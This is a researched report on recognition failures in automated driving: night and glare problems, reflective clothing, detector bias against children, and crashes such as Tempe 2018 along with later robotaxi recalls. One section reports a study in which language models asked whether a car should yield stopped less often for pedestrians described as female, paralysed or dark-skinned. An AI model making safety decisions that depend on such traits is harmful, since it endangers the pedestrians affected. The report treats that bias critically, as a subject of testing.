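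The problem occurred mainly in the dark. When the researchers filmed another car from five metres away as night fell, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. A drop like that matters only if it takes confidence below the system's detection threshold, and a system that accepts anything above 0.5 would still have detected the car. The effect also varied with the type of light. With one red and blue set, Faster R-CNN's confidence was below 0.4 in about a fifth of the frames, whereas a blue set caused little loss.

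The researchers tested components rather than a whole car. They used Tesla's camera but had no access to Tesla's detector, so the experiment can't show why Teslas have hit parked emergency vehicles, though it does make flashing lights a plausible contributor. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to such lights.

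Better training seems to help. The researchers retrained a detector, YOLOv3, on night pictures with artificial flashes and added software that removes glare. On real videos of emergency vehicles, the detector's average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71 and its lowest confidence from 0.18 to 0.59. Removing glare took only about five milliseconds per picture. But the researchers measured only confidence, so false positives may also have increased.

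### Pedestrians in the dark and in reflective clothing

Many cars that don't drive themselves still have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver fails to react to a pedestrian ahead. Testers can use these cars to study detection, decision and braking together on a real track.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, studied nearly 1,500 crashes to compare cars with and without this technology. According to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), cars with it had 32% fewer pedestrian injury crashes in daylight and 33% fewer under artificial lighting, but it made no difference on unlit roads at night.

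IIHS then tested whether more visible clothing or better street lighting would help. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models. Each car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult-sized dummy crossed the road in front of it. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and trousers
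- black trousers and a reflective jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, much like the pattern on road workers' clothing
- a white sweatshirt and trousers

The crosswalk was unlit or lit to either 10 lux or 20 lux, the level that federal guidance recommends. The table shows how much speed each car lost on average with its headlights on low beam. 100% means that the car stopped in time.

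| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
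| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With high beams on, no street lighting and the dummy dressed in black, the Honda slowed by 40%, the Mazda slowed by 68% and the Subaru came to a stop. Across all the tests, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the Mazda hit it in 88% and the Subaru hit it once.

The reflective strips are the most worrying result. Moving strips on the arms and legs help a driver recognise a walking person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them under any lighting. That is harder to dismiss than the other differences, some of which may be chance. The Subaru's single collision was 2% of its runs, which implies about 50 runs per car, or around four for each combination of clothing and light. That is too few to make much of the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% when the lighting improved.

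IIHS does not know why this happened. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), the journal article on the experiment, suggests that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms "too brittle". A track test can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only whether the car slowed. The car may have missed the dummy, or detected something without recognising it as a person.

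Newer cars do better in the dark but can still have trouble with workwear. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, repeated a 2019 night test at 25 mph with four cars from 2024 and 2025. The cars avoided the pedestrian dummy in 60% of runs, compared with none in 2019. The car news site Carscoops reports that the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four and the Honda Accord in two, which leaves the Chevrolet Malibu with one.

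When AAA dressed the dummy in the fluorescent, reflective clothes that road workers wear, the Accord hit it in all five night runs and the Model 3 hit it in none. With so few runs, neither change is conclusive on its own, though the Accord's result fits what IIHS found with another Honda. In daylight the clothing did not worsen the results, and the four cars avoided 95% of collisions, according to AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025).

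The German motoring club ADAC found similar trouble in six cars, including a Tesla Model Y, a Mercedes CLA and a BYD Seal. According to Fakti's *ADAC*, a Bulgarian news report on the test, the club first found a speed at which each car could avoid a dummy in ordinary clothes at night, then changed the clothes. Every car avoided an adult dummy in a simple warning vest, but almost all braked too late, or not at all, for one in full reflective workwear. All six recognised a child dummy in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes coped with one wearing reflective clothing and a school backpack. ADAC blames the way the software classifies people more than the sensors, and expects updates could fix many of the cars. It still advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing because human drivers see it better.

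Official tests give carmakers little reason to fix this problem. FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards* reports that the redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 has a good rating in IIHS's pedestrian test, which now covers day and night. But the dummies in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating doesn't establish that the new car brakes for pedestrians wearing reflective strips. In Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025), AAA's research director, Greg Brannon, says that carmakers do well on the official tests and less well outside them. If a developer tunes a system to one test dummy, different clothing alone can create a distribution shift.

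### Unfamiliar objects and other countries

An object detector normally reports only the kinds of object it has learned. The nuScenes dataset, for example, has labels for ten. If a sofa falls off a truck, a detector trained on those ten cannot label it correctly. It may report nothing, or draw a box around the sofa and label it a car. The standard score doesn't show which is more likely, because it counts only the ten labelled kinds. A detector could miss every sofa in the dataset and still score 100.

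In the closest measured result, YOLOv3 failed on most of Alcorn and colleagues' drawings of road objects in odd poses, which suggests that a detector can fail on an object even when it has a label for it. An unfamiliar object is harder still for a camera-based detector. Lidar has an advantage here because it returns points from an object such as a sofa whether or not the software has a label for it.

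A new country poses a milder version of the same problem, because its road signs may differ in shape and colour and its vehicles in size. Size matters because developers build typical sizes into some detectors. For the KITTI dataset, recorded in Germany, Song and colleagues set their system to start from a template car 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.56 tall. If the system placed that template inside an American pickup truck 5.9 metres long, 2 wide and 1.9 tall without resizing it, the two would overlap by only 43%, and the truck would count as missed under a rule requiring 50% overlap. The detector does adjust its template, but it learned how to do so from German traffic.

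The damaged datasets include a rough test of this effect, in which software changes the size of objects. BEVFormer's score fell from 41.7 to 17.6, a larger loss than in rain or fog. The score of CenterPoint, which uses lidar, fell only from 59.3 to 51.1. This is probably because a detector like BEVFormer that uses cameras has to estimate distance partly from how large an object looks, so it can mistake a small car for a distant one, while lidar measures distance directly.

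Countries differ in more than object size, and artificial resizing is a poor substitute for driving in another country. Detectors did worse at new locations in Beery and colleagues' wildlife camera study, which offers some evidence about unfamiliar places in general.

### Where a second sensor helps

Lidar can make up for a camera's weaknesses in darkness and simulated snow, but it is a poor backup in fog, which degrades both sensors. Radar is the natural choice in fog because its longer waves pass through droplets with much less loss, but it shows an object's shape only coarsely.

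An extra sensor helps only if it changes what the car does. In the IIHS clothing test, the Honda and the Mazda combined a camera with radar, while the Subaru used a pair of cameras to look ahead. Radar works equally well in the dark, yet the Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs. One possible explanation is that their software brakes for a pedestrian only if the camera confirms one, so the car would drive on even if the radar detected the dummy.

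Combining sensors can make detection worse when one of them fails. One fault in nuScenes-C removes part of the lidar's field of view but doesn't affect the cameras. Under this fault, RoboDistill's score fell from 70.5 to 47.3, below the 53.3 that its camera-only version scores. The system had no reliable way to detect that its lidar data had become misleading.

Cars that use more than one sensor can also have a problem that single-sensor cars can't, which is that the sensors get out of sync. If the camera picture is slightly older than the lidar recording, a moving car appears in two places at once. This fault cut RoboDistill's score from 70.5 to 59.9 and the score of RoboFusion, an earlier combined system, from 69.9 to 40.9.

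RoboDistill is also slow. Its most accurate version processes three pictures a second on a powerful data-centre chip, so a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres between one picture and the next. The smallest version loses less than a point of accuracy in most simulated weather, but it still processes just under six pictures a second.

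## Are some pedestrians missed more often than others?

Pedestrian detectors miss children much more often than adults. In the largest comparison by age, eight detectors missed an average of 44% of children and 24% of adults. The evidence on skin tone is weaker than news coverage suggests, because a gap reported in 2023 nearly disappeared when the researchers revised their results. Detectors may well miss wheelchair users more often too, but this is hard to measure because driving datasets contain so few of them.

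Driving datasets seldom record pedestrians' age, gender or skin tone. Researchers who want to compare groups have to judge these by eye, which works only if the person appears fairly large and clear in the picture. Most of their findings therefore concern people who ought to be easy to detect.

### Early studies of skin tone and age

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared detection of pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. It used BDD100K, a collection of driving pictures from New York and the San Francisco area. Pedestrians were sorted by the Fitzpatrick scale, which rates how easily skin burns in the sun, with types 1 to 3 counted as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. Labelers could not label small figures reliably, and even the same labeler gave the same picture different labels on different occasions. The researchers therefore kept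 only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, or about 70 by 143. That left 487 people in the main test, of whom 100 had darker skin.

Eight detectors found people with lighter and darker skin about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around those with darker skin. When a box had to overlap the true one by the usual 50%, average precision was 92.0 for lighter skin and 91.4 for darker skin. When the required overlap was 75%, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9. Under this stricter rule, a box 50 pixels wide fails if it sits just 8 pixels to one side. For a car, such an error is less serious than not finding the person at all.

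Even the gap in box accuracy is doubtful. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points either way, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin. In an appendix, they ran the same detectors on 3,513 people from BDD100K's training pictures, which was a fair test because these detectors had trained on a different dataset. This larger test deserves more weight than the headline result. Under the 75% rule, the gap disappeared, with scores of 62.0 for lighter skin and 62.2 for darker skin, but it came back at 3.5 points when they left out people who were partly hidden. Under the 50% rule, the detectors scored slightly higher on darker skin, 93.2 to 90.7.

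The study also did not find that darkness made detection worse for people with darker skin. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite it as evidence of a disadvantage in low light, but the night-time scores were higher for darker skin. The scores for darker skin come from only 15 people, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) compared how often detection methods miss children and adults. He labelled 589 pedestrians in city photographs and used published results from 33 methods, most of them older than today's neural networks. The methods missed children more often than adults, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 points among the 24 best methods. (The paper prints these as 0.04 and 0.07 "percentage points", but they are fractions.) The difference between women and men was about 1 point and could easily be chance.

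All 24 of the best methods missed children more often than adults. Their agreement is limited evidence of bias, because they were all tested on the same 41 or so children, who made up only 7% of the pedestrians. If those children happened to be standing where pedestrians are hard to detect, all the methods would have missed them more often. The photographs also weren't taken from cars.

The best detector in Brandão's comparison had a miss rate for children almost double that for adults, yet it still found more children than the next-best method. A carmaker that chose a detector only because it had the smallest gap between the two rates could end up with a car that misses more children.

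### Eight detectors, 19,524 adults and 591 children

*Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Li and colleagues, is a much larger study. The researchers took 8,311 pictures from four sets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Two people independently labelled the age and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and a third helped settle disagreements. The pictures contained 19,524 adults and 591 children.

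Four of the eight detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four are specialised for pedestrians. For each one, the researchers calculated the "equal opportunity difference", which compares the chance that the detector finds a person who is really there:

equal opportunity difference = miss rate for adults − miss rate for children

On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children, so they missed children 1.85 times as often. Subtracting the children's rate from the adults' gives −20.14 percentage points, where the minus sign means that the detectors missed children more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the sign alone doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage.

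These are the miss rates for age and skin tone:

| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
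| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |

The first four are the general detectors. All eight missed more children than adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and picture set. No carmaker would want a detector that misses 45% of clearly visible adults, so the better detectors are more informative. The gap between children and adults was larger for them in relative terms. Faster R-CNN missed one adult in 19 but one child in four.

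### Why detectors miss more children

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between children and adults mainly to size. Children's boxes tend to be smaller than adults', and the pedestrians whom the detectors miss also tend to have smaller boxes. A child 1.1 metres tall standing 20 metres away is as tall in the picture as a 1.76-metre adult at 32 metres. But the researchers didn't compare children with adults of the same height in the picture, so they can't tell how much of the gap is due to size.

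The remedy depends on why detectors miss children more often than adults. If size is the whole problem, a sharper camera or a detector that copes better with small objects should help with both children and distant adults. If the detectors have trained on too few children, developers need more pictures of them. Brandão notes that these are hard to collect because children are often in school when the cameras are running and some countries may restrict photographing them. Either way, a car is likely to detect a child later than an adult standing in the same spot.

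Brandão also suggests that children are harder to recognise because they run, play and bend down. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors do better on people with bent knees or elbows, which is some evidence against this. But most of those people were probably adults walking or holding phones, and their poses are rather different from that of a child crouching to pick up a ball.

The test pictures contain only 591 children, but the overall gap is too large to be due to chance. With that many children, chance moves one detector's miss rate by about 4 points either way. Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison after randomly discarding up to 80% of the adults, and the gap stayed much the same. The unequal numbers in the test therefore didn't cause the gap, though a shortage of children in the training pictures might have.

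The effect of darkness is less certain:

| | Adults | Children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.80% | 41.25% | 22.45 points |
| Night | 37.72% | 63.20% | 25.48 points |

Detectors clearly miss both children and adults more often in the dark. Li and colleagues conclude that darkness also worsens the bias against children, but their percentages imply that only 71 children appeared in the night pictures. With so few, chance can move the miss rate by about 11 points, so a 3-point increase in the gap is weak evidence of a worse bias. The ratio of children's miss rate to adults' actually fell, from 2.2 by day to 1.7 at night. The results for rain come from only 20 children.

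The night-time evidence is better for gender, because the pictures contain well over a thousand women and a similar number of men. By day, the detectors missed women and men equally often. At night, they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Over all the pictures, the gap was 1.19 percentage points, which was not significant.

The researchers propose brightening pictures and raising their contrast to improve both accuracy and fairness. They did not test this, and their figures on contrast offer little support for it. The average gap between children and adults was 18 points in both the lowest-contrast and highest-contrast pictures, and 21 points in those in between.

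These results may not apply to current cars, partly because the newest of the eight detectors, YOLOX, dates from 2021. But YOLOX had one of the two largest gaps in detection between children and adults, so newer detectors aren't necessarily fairer. Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which none of these tests covers.

### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

The first version of Li and colleagues' study, posted in August 2023, reported that detectors were 7.52 percentage points worse at finding people with darker skin. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), gave the figure as just over 7.5% and added that the bias grew in poor light. Press reports spread the finding further. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, said in the release that carmakers keep their detection software secret but usually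 build it on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" they have the same problem. Zhang was inferring this, as the researchers hadn't tested any carmaker's software.

In the later version, the detectors missed 30.15% of people with lighter skin and 29.71% of people with darker skin, a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction and too small to be significant. At night they missed 47.2% of lighter-skinned people and 44.0% of darker-skinned people, which also reverses what King's College London had announced. The press release has no correction.

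Both versions tested eight detectors on more than 8,000 pictures, and the gap between children and adults stayed at about 20 points, so the change probably came from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors on the people with skin-tone labels. They don't mention the revision in their list of threats to the study's validity. In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), an intermediate version, one sentence still lists skin tone among the significant biases, and the next gives the skin-tone gap as 0.44 points. The first sentence looks like a leftover from the earlier draft.

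There is good reason to trust the later figure. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues, and the counts match exactly, with 2,724 lighter-skinned people and 789 darker-skinned people in both studies. Wilson and colleagues' detectors had done slightly better for darker skin on these same people under the 50% rule, which fits the later figure but not the first. But the two studies can't count as independent confirmation, since both rely on the same 789 darker-skinned pedestrians.

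The near-zero average also combines two opposite tendencies. The four general detectors missed 6.2% of lighter-skinned people and 3.6% of darker-skinned people, while the pedestrian detectors missed 54.1% and 55.8%. Three of the eight detectors had significant gaps. Judging by the miss rates, these were RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, all of which did worse on lighter skin. Distribution shift may explain the pedestrian detectors' very high miss rates, because developers commonly train them on CityPersons, which shows European streets, and the skin-tone labels cover only American streets.

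Lighter skin itself is unlikely to make a person harder to detect. More likely, the two groups differed in some other way, such as clothing, background or distance. These explanations are hard to separate in real photographs, so Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, added tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. There they could change a pedestrian's skin tone, gender or body size and control the weather. They tested DETR, a detector with a newer design that processes the whole image at once. Skin tone and body size affected its performance, but the effect depended on which other people were in the scene, and fog and distance also mattered. Simulated skin and clothes may not look quite like real ones to a camera, so these results are more useful for finding causes than for estimating the size of a gap on real streets.

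Pathiraja and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' work as showing that older detectors miss darker-skinned people more often, so the first result has also entered the research literature. On present evidence, these detectors have no consistent bias against darker skin, though a particular detector could still have a gap of a few points in either direction.

### Legs, elbows and viewing angle

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used software to work out each pedestrian's pose instead of labelling it by eye. Their version of EuroCity Persons records the positions of 17 body points, such as the knees and ankles, and the direction each pedestrian is facing. Automating the labelling let them compare 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, released in 2025.

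With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The differences between poses were:

- People with straight legs close together had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people with bent or separated legs.
- People with straight elbows had a miss rate 4.9 points higher than people with a bent elbow.
- People seen from the side had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than those seen from the front and 6.3 points higher than those seen from behind.

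Straight legs usually mean a person is standing still, perhaps waiting at a kerb. A side view often means the person is crossing the road, which makes it the most worrying of the three. Size in the image doesn't explain these gaps. When the researchers repeated the tests with only people taller than 110 pixels, no gap changed by more than 1.5 points.

In a sample of nearly 200,000 people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's *h*, a measure of how large a difference between two rates is:

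*h* = 2 × |arcsin √*p*₁ − arcsin √*p*₂|

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. The formula gives more weight to differences between rates near zero, so a rise from 1% to 6% counts about three times as much as a rise from 45% to 50%. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average values for pose were between 0.07 and 0.16. Li and colleagues' average miss rates for children and adults give 0.43, so age makes a much larger difference than pose.

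Hidden legs affect the miss rate more than pose does. The rate rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, ear or nose. For the largest YOLOv12 model, a hidden left ankle added 33 points. A person whose ankle is behind a car usually has more of her body behind it too, so the ankle alone doesn't explain the increase. But a woman stepping out between parked cars is hidden in this way, and a driver would see her head and shoulders above the bonnet.

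Further training can reduce one gap and widen another. After the researchers trained the small YOLOv12 model on pedestrian pictures from CityPersons, the penalty for a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points. The best detector overall was a version of Cascade R-CNN trained on pedestrians, which missed 5.6% of people and had the smallest gaps. In Li and colleagues' study, another version of Cascade R-CNN also had one of the lowest miss rates but missed children five times as often as adults, so a detector that performs almost equally well across poses may still be poor at finding children.

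### Wheelchairs, canes and other mobility aids

Li and colleagues left out disability because they couldn't identify it consistently in pictures taken from cars. People using mobility aids are also mostly absent from large pedestrian datasets, according to the organisers of *AVA* (2023), a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

To get around this shortage, *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator whose pedestrians use a variety of mobility aids. Eshed Ohn-Bar of Boston University, a member of the team, later reported that leading perception models failed on people with mobility aids. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) notes that the best score on canes in a competition based on this work was 8%. That is very low, but a cane covers only a thin strip of the picture, and a detector can miss the cane and still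 find the person holding it.

Real pictures of pedestrians using mobility aids are becoming available. *PMMA* (2026), from Polytechnique Montréal, introduces a dataset of them, and the researchers tested seven detectors and three tracking programs on it. To measure bias, testers would need to count missed people separately from missed equipment.

Until then, the case that wheelchair users are at a disadvantage is mostly indirect. A wheelchair can hide a person's hips and legs, the parts whose absence reduced detection most in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests. A seated adult is also not much taller than a child, and small figures are harder to detect. But the wheelchair adds a large object that a detector could learn to recognise, given enough examples.

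### Bias in the decision to stop

A car can detect a pedestrian and still fail to give way. Human drivers give way to some pedestrians less readily than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Black pedestrians in the United States wait 32% longer at crossings than White ones. Some researchers now propose using general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, to make driving decisions. Yoldas and colleagues built a test called FairYield to find out whether such models treat pedestrians differently.

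To test models that read only text, the researchers started with 3,157 written descriptions of real street pictures in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They made copies of each description that differed only in a statement about the person, such as their gender, religion or disability, and asked each model whether the car should stop. Any systematic change in the answer therefore comes from the added words.

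Qwen-3, a small open model, changed its answers a great deal depending on how the pedestrian was described. It chose to stop in 92% of cases when the description gave no gender, in 61% when the pedestrian was female, and in only 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Llama-3.1 chose to stop in at least 99.6% of cases for every disability label except "paralysed", where the figure was 95%. Differences for GPT-4o, a much larger model, were mostly insignificant, and some of the significant ones were only about half a percentage point.

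The result for "paralysed" may be partly due to the wording. Describing someone as both paralysed and about to walk across the road makes little sense, and could reasonably lower a model's estimate of the chance that the person will cross. This explanation doesn't apply to "female". Even for "paralysed", the behaviour is unsafe, because a car should slow down when the description of someone at the kerb is confusing.

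Models that take images as input needed a different test because the researchers had no photographs of identical scenes with different people in them. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for her to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked whether the car should stop and, separately, which group the pedestrian seemed to belong to. A consistent model would always answer that the car should stop, but the typical stopping rate was 30% for the best of the four models and 1% for the worst.

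Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classed as "fair white" and for none it classed as dark-skinned. SPHINX showed the opposite tendency, stopping for 20% of people it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as White. These groups are the models' own guesses, so poor light alone could produce a gap. In a dim picture, a model might be more likely to guess that a person has dark skin and less likely to stop. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the surroundings may influence this test and consider it less robust than the one with text.

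None of these models is a deployed driving system. Apart from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, they have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. They answered questions about single pictures or short descriptions, without being trained for the task or controlling a car. The results are a reason to test any language model that a developer uses to decide when a car should give way, but they don't show how existing robotaxis behave.

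Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details from the description when one model describes the street and another decides what to do. They used Qwen-3-VL to write the original 3,346 descriptions, and the pedestrian's gender appeared 258 times, although they hadn't asked for it. They deleted those words by hand, but a car would need software to do this before the second model made its decision.

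## What part have recognition failures played in crashes and recalls?

Recognition failures contributed to at least one pedestrian's death and several recalls of robotaxi software, but they were rarely the only cause. In the best-documented crash (Tempe, Arizona, 2018), the car detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before hitting her. In other incidents, the car recognised the hazard but kept driving.

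The software may fail to detect a hazard, give it the wrong label, or lose track of it after detecting it. It may also recognise the hazard but choose a bad response, in which case a better detector would not have helped.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

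Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It relabelled a woman repeatedly as she walked steadily across the road, and each time it treated her as a new object.

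| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
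| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software mislabelled the woman every time, but losing the record of her movement probably did more harm than the wrong labels. An object that has been moving steadily from left to right across the lanes is an obvious danger, even if the software labels it a bicycle.

Even the right label might not have been enough to prevent the crash. The software assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from their speed, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so the design handled an ordinary situation badly.

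The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

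Rough calculations from the NTSB's figures suggest that the car had room to stop when the software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle. It was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away and needed at least 27 metres to stop at Uber's maximum braking. The tyres and the road would have allowed a stop in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly.

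Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The real car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

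The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's lax oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

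The Tempe crash is weak evidence about image recognition in particular, because all the labels in the NTSB's timeline came from radar or lidar, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. The crash shows more clearly how an unstable label can disrupt prediction, whichever sensor it comes from.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away and braked in time. The developers had studied this crash closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

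### Hazards that cars missed or lost

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. It relies on cameras alone, so Tesla added a function that is meant to detect when glare or something in the air degrades the picture, and warn the driver. The regulator NHTSA began investigating this function in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

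In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before the collision. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, but NHTSA doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

The missing warning may be a more serious failure than the cameras' inability to see, because a driver who isn't warned may trust the car until it is too late to take over. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

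In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026). It was still at that stage in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA has raised a concern about the system but has not yet concluded that it has a defect.

Smoke caused a similar problem for Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it back out. In July Zoox recalled the software in its 105 cars because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, the company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other event of this kind.

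Based on Zoox's account, the car appears to have failed to detect the fire scene, but it is unclear how much the car could have seen. The firefighters had not yet put out cones, and smoke thick enough to hide a fire scene might also confuse a person, so the failure isn't clearly a case of brittleness. Still, a cautious human driver would at least have noticed the smoke and slowed down.

The clearest case of lost tracking is an earlier Zoox recall. In May 2025 an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox car in San Francisco, and the rider fell beside the car. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explained that a stationary or barely moving car could stop detecting a person lying in certain places right next to it. The recall covered 270 vehicles. Few test pictures of pedestrians would reveal this fault, because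 the person must be on the ground in one of those places beside the car.

### Hazards that cars recognised

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. In May Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 cars because on faster roads the cars might slow for such water without stopping, according to the company's report in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

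The car had recognised the water, but depth is harder to judge, and Waymo's word "potentially" suggests that the car's assessment was uncertain. The car may have underestimated the depth, or estimated it correctly and accepted too much risk. In either case it should have stopped, because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than driving into deep water.

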